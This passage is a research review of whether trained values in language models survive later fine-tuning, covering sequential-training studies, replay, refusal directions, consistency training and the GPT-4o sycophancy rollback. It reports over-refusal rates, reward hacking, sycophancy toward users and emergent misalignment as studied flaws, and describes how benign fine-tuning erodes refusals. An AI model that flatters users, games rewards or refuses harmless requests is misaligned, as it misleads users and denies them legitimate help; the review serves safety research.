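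An average over several tests can hide a severe loss in one of them. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about financial documents, with eight seeds, and then tested three narrow skills. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a filing, by 3.52 points at writing commands for a search tool, and by 30.16 points at sorting requests into five categories (from 93.75% to 63.59%), for an average loss of 11.4 points. Sorting accuracy also varied widely between seeds, from 49% to 77%, even though LoRA trained only 0.034% as many parameters as the model contains.

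Partway through training, the model began to make some of its sorting errors by inventing categories, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", instead of using the five permitted ones. It later invented categories less often but increasingly chose the wrong one of the five. Yuan's starting model had learned the sorting labels during an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning, so it was partly forgetting an earlier edit, not just losing general ability.

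At least 96% of the reward margin in Yuan's runs came from rejected responses becoming less probable, while preferred responses stayed about as probable as before. Yuan added a term to the loss that keeps the probability of preferred responses steady, so plain DPO might behave differently. The sorting skill declined even with this term.

Yuan's scoring method affected the results almost as much as the training did. At one point during training, accuracy at extracting details appeared to collapse to 61.6% under the strict scoring rule. Many of the answers marked wrong were ones such as "1" where the expected answer was "Item 1". When Yuan counted these as correct, accuracy was 98.8%.

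## Whether trained values survive later training on other tasks

Most of those experiments followed one value edit with another. Companies also give assistants a lot of training that has nothing to do with values, such as fine-tuning them to write code, summarise documents or answer specialist questions. Plaut found safety training 84% intact, but the only later training was for helpfulness on the same kinds of task.

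### Three ordinary tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to train two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they ran the tasks in all six possible orders. After every stage they gave the model 240 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons, and used a judge model to classify which replies were harmful.

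All twelve runs ended with more harmful replies than they began with. Averaged over the six orders, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, while Llama's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order. When the researchers repeated one order with three seeds, Llama's results had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the range.

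The effect of order is clearest when Llama is trained on science questions. Harmful compliance rose only to 10.4% when science was the first task, but averaged 47.7% when it was the last. Some of that damage came from the two earlier tasks, so it is fairer to compare the change during the science stage alone. For every task, the table gives the average change from before to after its stage, in percentage points.

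| Task | Llama, when first | Llama, second | Llama, last | Mistral, when first | Mistral, second | Mistral, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +4.6 | +7.1 | +17.3 | +13.3 | +11.7 | +6.0 |
| Code | +24.6 | +6.7 | −8.3 | +7.1 | −2.5 | −11.9 |
| Summaries | +22.9 | +5.8 | +2.5 | +16.3 | +10.4 | −0.6 |

On Llama, the same science questions did nearly four times as much harm when they came last as when they came first. Training that is almost harmless to a fresh model can do real damage to one already trained on other tasks. But in every other case in the table, including the science questions on Mistral, the task did the most harm when it came first.

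Training on code last even reduced harmful compliance, though the models may not have become more cautious. A model just trained on thousands of code examples might write worse answers to harmful requests, and a judge could count a useless answer as safe. Mistral doesn't seem to have regained its caution, since by the end of training it refused only about 4% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 13%.

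Successive stages of training on the same kind of task can also cause damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three stages, and harmful compliance rose by 22.9 points on Llama and 17.5 on Mistral. In the main experiment, a single code stage with the same number of updates raised harmful compliance by 24.6 and 7.1 points when it came first. Splitting the training therefore made almost no difference on Llama and seemed to increase the damage on Mistral, although these are single runs.

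A third model, Gemma-2-9B, was much less affected. Its harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

### Two kinds of replay

Replay is the obvious remedy, but it can mean two different things. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 stored examples into each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful reply. The training loss was

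$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta L_{\text{answers}}+\alpha L_{\text{match}}$$

The term $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to give the stored replies. The term $L_{\text{match}}$ is the average squared difference between the model's logits and the original model's logits on the same text, which trains the model to keep its earlier behavior, whatever that was. The researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 to test each kind of replay alone and both together.

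The table gives averages over three of the orders. Over-refusal is the share of requests the model refused in a test of harmless requests that look especially suspicious.

| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
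| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supplied answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two thirds of these harmless requests. Llama's over-refusal rate grew only slightly, apparently because it was already so high. On an easier set of harmless requests, its over-refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

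Matching kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Matching is therefore the better method for preserving an earlier edit. Supplied answers reduced Mistral's harmful compliance far below its original rate, which is closer to making a new safety edit at every stage than to preserving the old one.

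Using both kinds of stored examples together made the order of the tasks matter much less. Across all six orders, final harmful compliance ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama, though over-refusal on Mistral still varied from 56.0% to 67.8%. In two of the orders on Mistral, increasing the share of harmless stored examples from 30% to 50% cut over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

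A company using the matching method for a series of value edits would also have to decide which model to match. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched the original model throughout, which makes sense when the new tasks aren't supposed to change its values. But if a company trained its assistant to be honest and then kind, matching the original model during the kindness training would work against the honesty edit wherever the stored prompts called for honesty. The company would need to match the honest model instead, and choose a new model to match after every edit.

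### What task scores and the refusal direction missed

The scores on the three tasks did not reflect any of this. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 out of 100 with every kind of training, while its harmful compliance went from about 1% to about 70%. Average losses on earlier tasks were also small, at most 2.3 points. None of the three tasks contains a request that a model ought to refuse, so a model can score just as well whether it refuses too little or too much.

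Measuring the model's internals did not solve the problem either. Researchers often summarise refusal as a single direction in a model's activations, computed from harmful and harmless prompts in the same way as a steering vector. Removing this direction stops most refusals in many models, so a developer might reasonably hope that a model that keeps the direction still refuses harmful requests.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the direction's cosine similarity to the original was a poor guide to harmful compliance. On Mistral, the similarity was 0.74 without replay and 0.72 with supplied answers, but the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Matching kept the similarity at 0.98, but the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests.

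After training with supplied answers, Llama's refusals seem to have stopped depending on the refusal direction. Removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of refusals, compared with 69% in the original model and 71% after training with matching. Training with supplied answers may have created another route to refusal, or the direction may now be easier to find in a different layer. The researchers looked at one layer per model and tested the removal on 60 prompts, so they can't tell which.

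The old direction can still be useful for repairs. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned copy:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,rr^\top\tilde W$$

Here $r$ is the original direction and $\tilde W$ is the part of the weight matrix $W$ that is most active on harmful prompts. The change strengthens whatever the matrix already outputs along $r$, mostly when the prompt is harmful. Against a medical model made from Llama 2, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request succeeded 31% of the time. A simpler version of the repair, which used all of $W$, cut this to 4%. Using the medical model's own refusal direction instead of $r$ cut it only to 25%.

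So the later layers of the medical model must still have responded to the original direction. This is compatible with the Llama result, because a direction can be enough to cause refusal without being its only cause. However, the medical model had not lost much of its tendency to refuse, since even before the repair it refused every harmful request in the test that used no attack.

### Whether a lost value is erased or suppressed

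If a value disappears from a model's behaviour, the weights that supported it may have been overwritten, or they may still be there but blocked. The difference matters because a suppressed value could come back. This can happen with facts. In one case, part of an erased fact about the Eiffel Tower returned after two unrelated erasures.

The idea of "spurious forgetting", which Hou and colleagues describe in their survey, came partly from a safety experiment. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. After they trained it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it stopped refusing altogether. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its refusal rate returned to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues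 thought it implausible that ten examples had erased the effect of more than 100,000 earlier ones.

Refusing may be easy to learn, so a quick recovery does not prove that the old safety training was still there. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer every harmful prompt with one fixed refusal, mixing in ordinary instructions. It learned this in about 100 steps, even for harmful prompts it had not seen. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. A model with no safety training to recover might therefore also have done well after ten refusals.

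Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies is better evidence. They taught a model facts about 100,000 imaginary people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After brief retraining on half of the old questions, the model answered the other half with 96% accuracy. It could not have worked out one invented person's birthday from another's, so it must have kept the facts and lost only the ability to produce them on request.

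That test is less conclusive for values. A model can't learn one person's birthday by practicing on other people's, but it can learn the rule "refuse dangerous requests" from a handful of examples. A model that passes after practice may therefore have recovered the old rule or learned it again.

Zheng and colleagues traced much of the loss to the model's lowest layers and found that freezing those layers helped. In the biography experiment, freezing them raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. In the safety experiment, the model complied with nearly all harmful requests after the obedience training. Freezing the bottom six layers during that training reduced compliance to about 1%, while freezing three reduced it to about 80%. However, a model with more frozen layers learns new tasks more slowly.

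### How new facts hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how a model can forget facts and then recover them. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details, such as home towns, came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from B's lists. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

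The collapse happens because the model processes questions about different people in similar ways, so training on whatever the new facts have in common also changes its responses to the old questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a score of 3 to the correct old answer, Leeds, 2 to another old answer, York, and 1 to a new answer, Lima. If training adds 3 points to every new answer, Lima beats Leeds by 4 to 3. Leeds still beats York, so the fact is intact, and the model would answer correctly again if the 3 points were removed.

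Recall of the old facts partly recovers with further training. The network rescales its activations to a fixed length, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish one person from another. This eventually makes the new facts harder to recall too, so once the model has learned them individually, further training shrinks the shift. Meanwhile, small changes to each old fact keep accumulating and cause a slow decline that is not reversible in the same way. Subtracting the shared shift from the model's output scores eliminated the collapse in recall and left only the slow decline.

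The researchers found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, it became worse at recalling real facts it had known before, then partly recovered. It did not recover when they fine-tuned it on which companies made certain real products. The kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training never removed it. In both cases, the researchers restored most of the lost facts by deleting the largest direction from each matrix's weight update. Deleting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

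Value edits probably resemble the products more than the invented people, because kindness training is meant to teach what its examples have in common. If so, honesty lost during kindness training would not return with more kindness training, although a developer might be able to recover it by editing the weights. This is extrapolation, as Palit and colleagues tested only facts.

### Values that reverse quickly and return faster

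Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied reversals of behaviour directly. They trained models to respond safely to harmful requests, then trained them on unsafe replies until they no longer did so, and then trained them on the safe replies again. They did the same with broadly misaligned behaviour and with positive and negative film reviews. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and all training was supervised fine-tuning.

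In the second stage, the models quickly returned to their starting level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models were just as unstable, and a few training steps on harmless data removed most of their bad behaviour.

Their theory splits the effect of a training step into two parts. In the simplest case, where a reply is a single token, the change in the model's probability $s$ of giving an aligned reply is proportional to

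$$s(1-s)\left[(1-s)\,c_--s\,c_++D\right]$$

Here $D$ measures how much more closely the training data resemble the model's aligned replies than its other replies, while $c_+$ and $c_-$ measure how concentrated the model is on a few replies of each kind. Each $c$ is the sum of the squared probabilities within that kind, so $c_+$ is 1 if the model has only one aligned reply and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. Huang and colleagues call the terms without $D$ the rebound force.

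Suppose a model replies safely 90% of the time and $c_-$ is 0.1. With ten equally likely safe replies, the rebound force is $0.01-0.09=-0.08$. With one fixed refusal, it is $0.01-0.9=-0.89$, about eleven times as strong. $D$ cancels this force while the company keeps training on the same safe replies. Once the data change, $D$ no longer cancels it and safety falls. The name "rebound" is slightly misleading, because the force depends only on the model's current replies and doesn't point towards the original model in particular.

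The experiments fit this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed refusal to replies in ten different styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during a second stage of training, even when that stage used ordinary instructions instead of unsafe replies.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing short fixed refusals with replies that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They trained three models for safety with each kind of reply, then fine-tuned them on harmless data. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

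| Safety data and model | Fixed refusals, before and after | Explained refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SorryBench, Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| BeaverTails, third model | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models with explained refusals ended up safer every time. But they started out safer, and in the first row they lost more safety, 30 points compared with 26. Only the last row shows a clear improvement in how well safety lasted. Even with explained refusals, all three models gave harmful replies more than half the time after training on harmless data.

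Huang and colleagues' third stage is the most informative about the effect of training history. They took models whose safety rate had fallen back to within half a percentage point of its starting value and trained them again on the safe replies. Models that had received longer safety training in the first round became safe faster the second time. The ten-refusal experiment lacked this comparison. Because all these models behaved the same at the start of the third stage, the ease of the task cannot explain why some learned it faster than others.

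The researchers also measured the probability the models assigned to the original safe replies. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average probability per token (the geometric mean) was about 25% in the original model. In models that had gone through safety training and then been trained back, it was about 32% if the first stage had lasted 128 steps and 35% if it had lasted 1,024. This lasting increase may partly reflect wording, because another model had written all the safe replies in its own style. The weights might therefore have retained more of that style than of the reasons the replies were safe.

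Two assistants with the same safety score can respond differently to the next round of training. This can help a company restore a lost value, but it is a problem if the company has trained a bad disposition out of its assistant, because Huang and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour also came back faster in models that had shown it before.

### When later training strengthens an old disposition

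Later training can also strengthen an existing disposition, even when no data was chosen for that purpose. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. Some have the model write one or more replies to a prompt, then select or revise the replies and train the model on the result. Two others give the model a prompt with and without a misleading cue, such as the user's own wrong answer to a sum, and train it to respond to both versions as it does to the one without the cue. Developers like these methods because they need few or no human labels.

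Africa and Mani fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have a known flaw, then applied seven consistency methods in more than 600 runs. The flaws were reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment, reliance on accidental patterns in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong arithmetic. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points for the two methods that use misleading cues, one of which trains the model's activations to match and the other its replies.

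| Existing flaw | Runs in which it shrank | Matching activations | Matching replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Accidental patterns | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The researchers suggest that consistency training weakens brittle behaviour and strengthens behaviour that is the same in many situations. Reward hacking takes a different form in each task, while a sycophantic reply nearly always follows the same pattern of agreement and praise. As evidence, they compared the replies that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote during the labelling step. The two models differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is only indirect, because comparing two models doesn't test how stable one model's behaviour is.

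Selection may explain the growth in sycophancy. If a model writes three replies and trains on the one it finds most probable, flattery will increase when the most probable replies are the flattering ones. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring reply makes a flaw more common when higher-scoring replies have more of it, and less common when they have less. But in most of their tests the scores had little to do with the flaw, and skipping selection often reduced reward hacking as much or more. Training a model on its single most likely reply also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs, and barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points). Having the model revise its replies before training on them raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. So selection and revision may matter for sycophancy in particular, although the difference from plain self-training was statistically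 clear for only one method.

The result depends on the model's initial behavior and earlier training. Earlier researchers had used the two cue-based methods to reduce sycophancy in models whose replies to plain prompts were usually honest. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the plain replies they learned to copy were often sycophantic too. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained before the researchers made them sycophantic. It had almost no effect (−0.2 points) in versions that had first been through the developer's instruction and preference training.

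The effects of earlier training can persist in the data a model writes for later training, as well as in its weights. If kindness training made an assistant slightly too agreeable, later training on its own outputs could make it more so, even if its developers didn't intend this.

Consistency training also weakened refusals, which it was not meant to change. In a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the flaw Africa and Mani had planted became less common.

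## What counts as stability over a long series, and how to test for it

In nearly all of Africa and Mani's runs, models became slightly more willing to help with harmful requests, although the training had a different purpose. A company could probably accept one increase that small, but whether it could accept twenty depends on how they add up. Anyone who claims that value editing is stable therefore has to say what happens as edits accumulate.

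### Three limits

Suppose a company makes a series of value edits to a model $\theta_0$, and $\theta_k$ is the model after $k$ edits. The series is stable if three things stay within limits the company set in advance: how well $\theta_k$ retains earlier edits, how much $\theta_k$ varies with the order of the edits, and how much general ability it has lost compared with $\theta_0$. Those limits must not loosen as the series gets longer.

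For retention, let $s_j(\theta)$ be a model's score on the trait that edit $j$ targets. The share of that edit's gain that survives after $k$ edits is

$$\rho_{j,k}=\frac{s_j(\theta_k)-s_j(\theta_{j-1})}{s_j(\theta_j)-s_j(\theta_{j-1})}$$

In the example from the start, honesty training raised the honesty score from 50 to 70, and caution training then lowered it to 58, so 8 of the 20 points gained, or 40%, survived. A company might require every edit to keep at least 80% of its gain. Requiring only an average of 80% would be too lenient, because nine intact edits and one that has vanished average 90% and would pass.

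To test whether order matters, the company makes the same edits in different orders and compares the final scores on each trait. It might allow these scores to vary by up to 3 points more than they vary between random seeds.

For general ability, Kim and colleagues average a model's scores $c_e$ on $K$ tests unrelated to the preference data, and define the loss as

$$F(\theta)=C(\theta_{\text{ref}})-C(\theta),\qquad C(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}c_e(\theta)$$

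The study covered a single round of DPO, so its reference was the model before any of this training. In a series, each round normally uses the previous version as its reference, so the formula would measure change from zero again at every edit. The limit therefore has to apply to $C(\theta_0)-C(\theta_k)$, the difference between the original model and the model after $k$ edits.

Edits that do nothing would pass all of these checks, so each edit must also produce its intended gain when the company makes it. Some losses are deliberate. Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, where good behaviour decays, from alignment conflict, where two norms in force can't both be satisfied. If a company trains its assistant to be blunt about medical risks and later decides that this was a mistake, the retention limit should no longer cover the first edit, so the company needs a list of the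 earlier edits that still count.

### Why two edits cannot show the trend

Plaut found that an average of 84% of a safety gain survived one later round of training. That figure alone doesn't determine how much would survive a long series of edits. If every later edit preserved 84% of what remained, about 17% of the gain would be left after ten. If the first later edit removed 16% of the original gain and each loss after that were half the one before, at least 68% would survive however long the series ran.

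The starting figure also varies widely. In one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, harmlessness training left only 31% of the helpfulness margin. Three successive edits with that effect would leave 3%.

The same problem affects general ability. The table shows the total points lost under three invented patterns, each of which begins with a 0.5-point loss.

| Cost of each edit | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 50 edits |
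|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| $0.5/n$ for the $n$th edit | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half the previous cost | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After two edits, the three models' total losses differ by at most a quarter of a point, which few tests could detect. After 50, the first model is ruined and the other two are fine. The losses follow linear, logarithmic and bounded patterns, as do the upper limits on weight growth in factual editing. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, but it would take about 12,000 edits to reach 5 points. A useful claim of stability therefore includes the number of edits it covers.

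None of these patterns includes a sudden collapse, although some runs of factual edits looked healthy for hundreds of edits before one.

Order effects are even harder to extrapolate. An experiment with two edits tests only one pair, but a series of ten edits contains 45 pairs. Suppose swapping each pair moved the honesty score by 1 point. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel and typically leave a difference of about 7 points, but if they were all the same, the difference would be 45 points. Edits might also interact in groups of three or more, which experiments on pairs can't detect.

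### The longest series of alignment tasks

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on six alignment tasks in a row, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The tasks covered following instructions, matching human-written answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, a second safety dataset and truthfulness. A judge model scored the replies. For every task except the last, the researchers subtracted the score straight after training on that task from the score at the end of the series, then averaged the differences, so a negative average means forgetting.

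| Training | Average final score, out of 100 | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| L2P (learned prompts) | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| With replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| A separate model for each task | 54.8 | – |
| All tasks together | 57.0 | – |

Plain sequential training ended 17 points below joint training. Retention alone is a poor target, because L2P showed no forgetting and still had the lowest final score.

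LifeAlign uses replay and adds two changes. It multiplies the DPO loss by $(1-\sigma(r))^2$, where $r$ is the scaled gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This factor is 0.25 when the gap is zero and about 0.014 when $r$ is 2, so comparisons the model has already mastered hardly affect training. After each task, LifeAlign also removes the weakest components of the LoRA update, then splits the rest into a part along earlier updates and a part at right angles to them. It halves the first part before adding both to the weights. The new loss alone raised the final score from 49.1 to 51.8, and changing the weight update alone raised it to 55.6.

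LifeAlign's average score matched that of joint training, but it scored 46.5 on the helpfulness task, compared with 54.0 for joint training. Higher scores on truthfulness and safety made up the difference. LifeAlign's advantage over plain replay also depended on the model, and was less than a point with Mistral.

Li and colleagues ran three of the 720 possible orders. In the reverse order, the average change on earlier tasks was +0.5 for LifeAlign and −3.4 for replay. They reported no separate test of general ability, so the experiment provides no evidence about the third limit. They classify only two of the six datasets as concerning values, and both are about harmful content.

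The other dedicated experiments are shorter. In *COPR* (2024), Zhang, Gui and colleagues trained Llama-7B on three preference tasks (answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone). Ordinary DPO with replay keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected replies in old examples, so the model can overfit those examples. Their method instead stores a fixed target for how the model should divide its probability among the ranked replies to an old prompt. It penalises departures from this target, and the penalty increases with forgetting.

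Across four task orders, the method's average final score ranged from 0.762 to 0.784 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average drop in score on earlier tasks varied more, from 0.006 to 0.049. Retraining on all the data together scored slightly higher on every task, by 0.007 to 0.016, but its scores varied by 0.04 or more between runs, so the gap could be due to chance.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tracks resistance to attacks, truthfulness and general ability over four stages of fine-tuning, with three seeds. Leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients preserved safety and task performance better than standard fine-tuning. However, its summary scores are averages over the four stages, so they cannot show whether the declines grew from one stage to the next. *φ-DPO* (2026) applies DPO to a longer sequence of eight tasks, but these teach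 skills, such as reading text in images, rather than values, and the preferred response is the correct answer.

### Losses that reverse

Experiments on other skills show that the first few stages can be misleading. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search tool, then on customer service for online shops, and finally on following instructions.

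| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instructions | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 | 79.0 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 79.5 |

The search stage lowered the mathematics score by 2.5 points. After the customer-service stage the score was 6, slightly worse than before any training and far below the 21 or so that a straight-line projection would predict. The final stage restored part of the lost mathematics score, most of the lost search ability and all of the points lost on the general exam. Training a model to follow instructions is unlikely to teach it 12 points' worth of exam knowledge, so the model had probably kept the knowledge and stopped showing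 it.

This series would have seemed nearly harmless if testing had stopped after the second stage, and disastrous if it had stopped after the third. Wang and colleagues used one fixed order, chosen to resemble a realistic pipeline, so their results can't show how much this pattern depends on the order.

As a remedy, they train separate LoRA modules and route each task to the appropriate ones. This brought the search score to 49.7, close to the 49.9 of a model trained only for search. Routing is less promising for values, because a reply to a weak business plan, for example, has to be both honest and kind.

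Chen and colleagues compared methods on a longer sequence of 15 simple text-classification tasks, using a small model, T5-Large. Plain sequential LoRA training averaged 34.5 in one task order and 55.8 in another. O-LoRA, which keeps each new update at right angles to the earlier ones, varied by only 1.7 points across orders and showed little forgetting. Yet on Li and colleagues' six alignment tasks, O-LoRA had the worst forgetting of any method, losing an average of 18.3 points on the judge's scores. The two studies used different models as well as different tasks, but a method's record on classification is still weak evidence of how it will perform on preferences.

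The longest series in these experiments has only six alignment tasks, which is very short. A company that made one value edit a month would match it in six months. Chen and colleagues call continual alignment the least studied stage of continual learning and ask for benchmarks with more than 50 tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies already update models in series of about this length. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. It withdrew its 25 April update after three days because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

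OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. The update it describes combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change "had looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

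OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Scores on the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

This may not be a case of interference between value edits. If nobody measured sycophancy in the release tests, one of the changes could have raised it alone without anyone noticing, or several small increases could have added up. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train versions with each change left out, and it describes no such experiment in its account. OpenAI also doesn't state there whether each update starts from the previous release, so the case is better evidence about combining changes than about making them in sequence.

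OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but without a corresponding test, that principle alone did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

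### A test for a long series

To test whether its edits are stable, a company could start by keeping the original model and comparing every release with it. On an exam of 1,000 questions, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 1.8 points if their results are independent. Giving both models the same questions reduces this to about 0.7 points if 5% of the answers change between right and wrong, but a loss of 0.5 points is still too small to detect.

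If the company compares each release only with the last one, it could approve a loss of 0.5 points every time and never see a warning. After ten edits, the model would be 5 points below the original, a drop that the same exam would probably detect. If the company relies on a judge model, it should also rescore the original model each time, because an update to the judge can shift every score.

After each edit, the company should test the new edit and retest every earlier one still in force. If all twelve edits in a series stay in force, that makes 78 trait tests in total, which take little compute compared with training.

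Earlier test results may not hold after a model is trained further, so the model needs to be tested again. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers describe as fragile became much less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. The main experiments used a single training step, and safety was still well below its earlier level after hundreds of steps. A company could check for this weakness by briefly fine-tuning a copy of each release on harmless data and testing both versions.

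Between full tests, the company could track how far the model has moved. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes experiments that measured the KL divergence between a trained model and its starting point, or how much their output probabilities differ. The divergence on the new task's data alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measuring it requires no old data, so it is a warning sign that is easy to check. But a successful value edit is supposed to change the model's outputs, and KL divergence doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

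To measure order effects, the company could run the whole series forwards and backwards from the original model. Each pair of edits then occurs in both orders, although two runs aren't enough to tell which pairs are responsible for a difference. Running the series in a few random orders would help identify them, and repeating one order with several seeds would show how much variation to expect by chance. Some series can't be fully reversed because the data for one edit depends on an earlier edit. This would happen if people wrote the kindness comparisons by correcting replies from the model after the honesty edit.

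The last comparison is between the sequentially edited model and one trained jointly from the original model. If the sequential model is worse, editing in sequence probably caused the damage. If both models have the same weakness, the goals may conflict or the data may be poor, and a better sequential method is unlikely to help. A sequential method can outperform joint training, although researchers often call joint training the upper bound. Li and colleagues' sequential method scored 54.4 on the harmlessness task, while their jointly trained model scored 50.2. The result of joint training also depends on how much weight each dataset gets.

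Joint retraining avoids forgetting between edits and removes the need to choose their order. But the company has to keep all its old data, which privacy rules may forbid. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes full retraining as often impractical because of data privacy and the time and computation it takes. Wang and colleagues add that, for models that learn by using tools, replaying earlier tasks also requires maintaining the old training environments and reward systems.

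The cost depends mostly on how often the company retrains. Suppose twelve edits have equal amounts of data and the cost is proportional to the data. Retraining once at the end, as a check, costs about as much as the series itself. Retraining from the original model for every release costs $1+2+\dots+12=78$ units, compared with 12 for sequential editing. A compromise is to edit in sequence and retrain on all the data so far after the sixth and twelfth edits, for a total of 30 units. No sequential run would then be longer than the six tasks that Li and colleagues tested.
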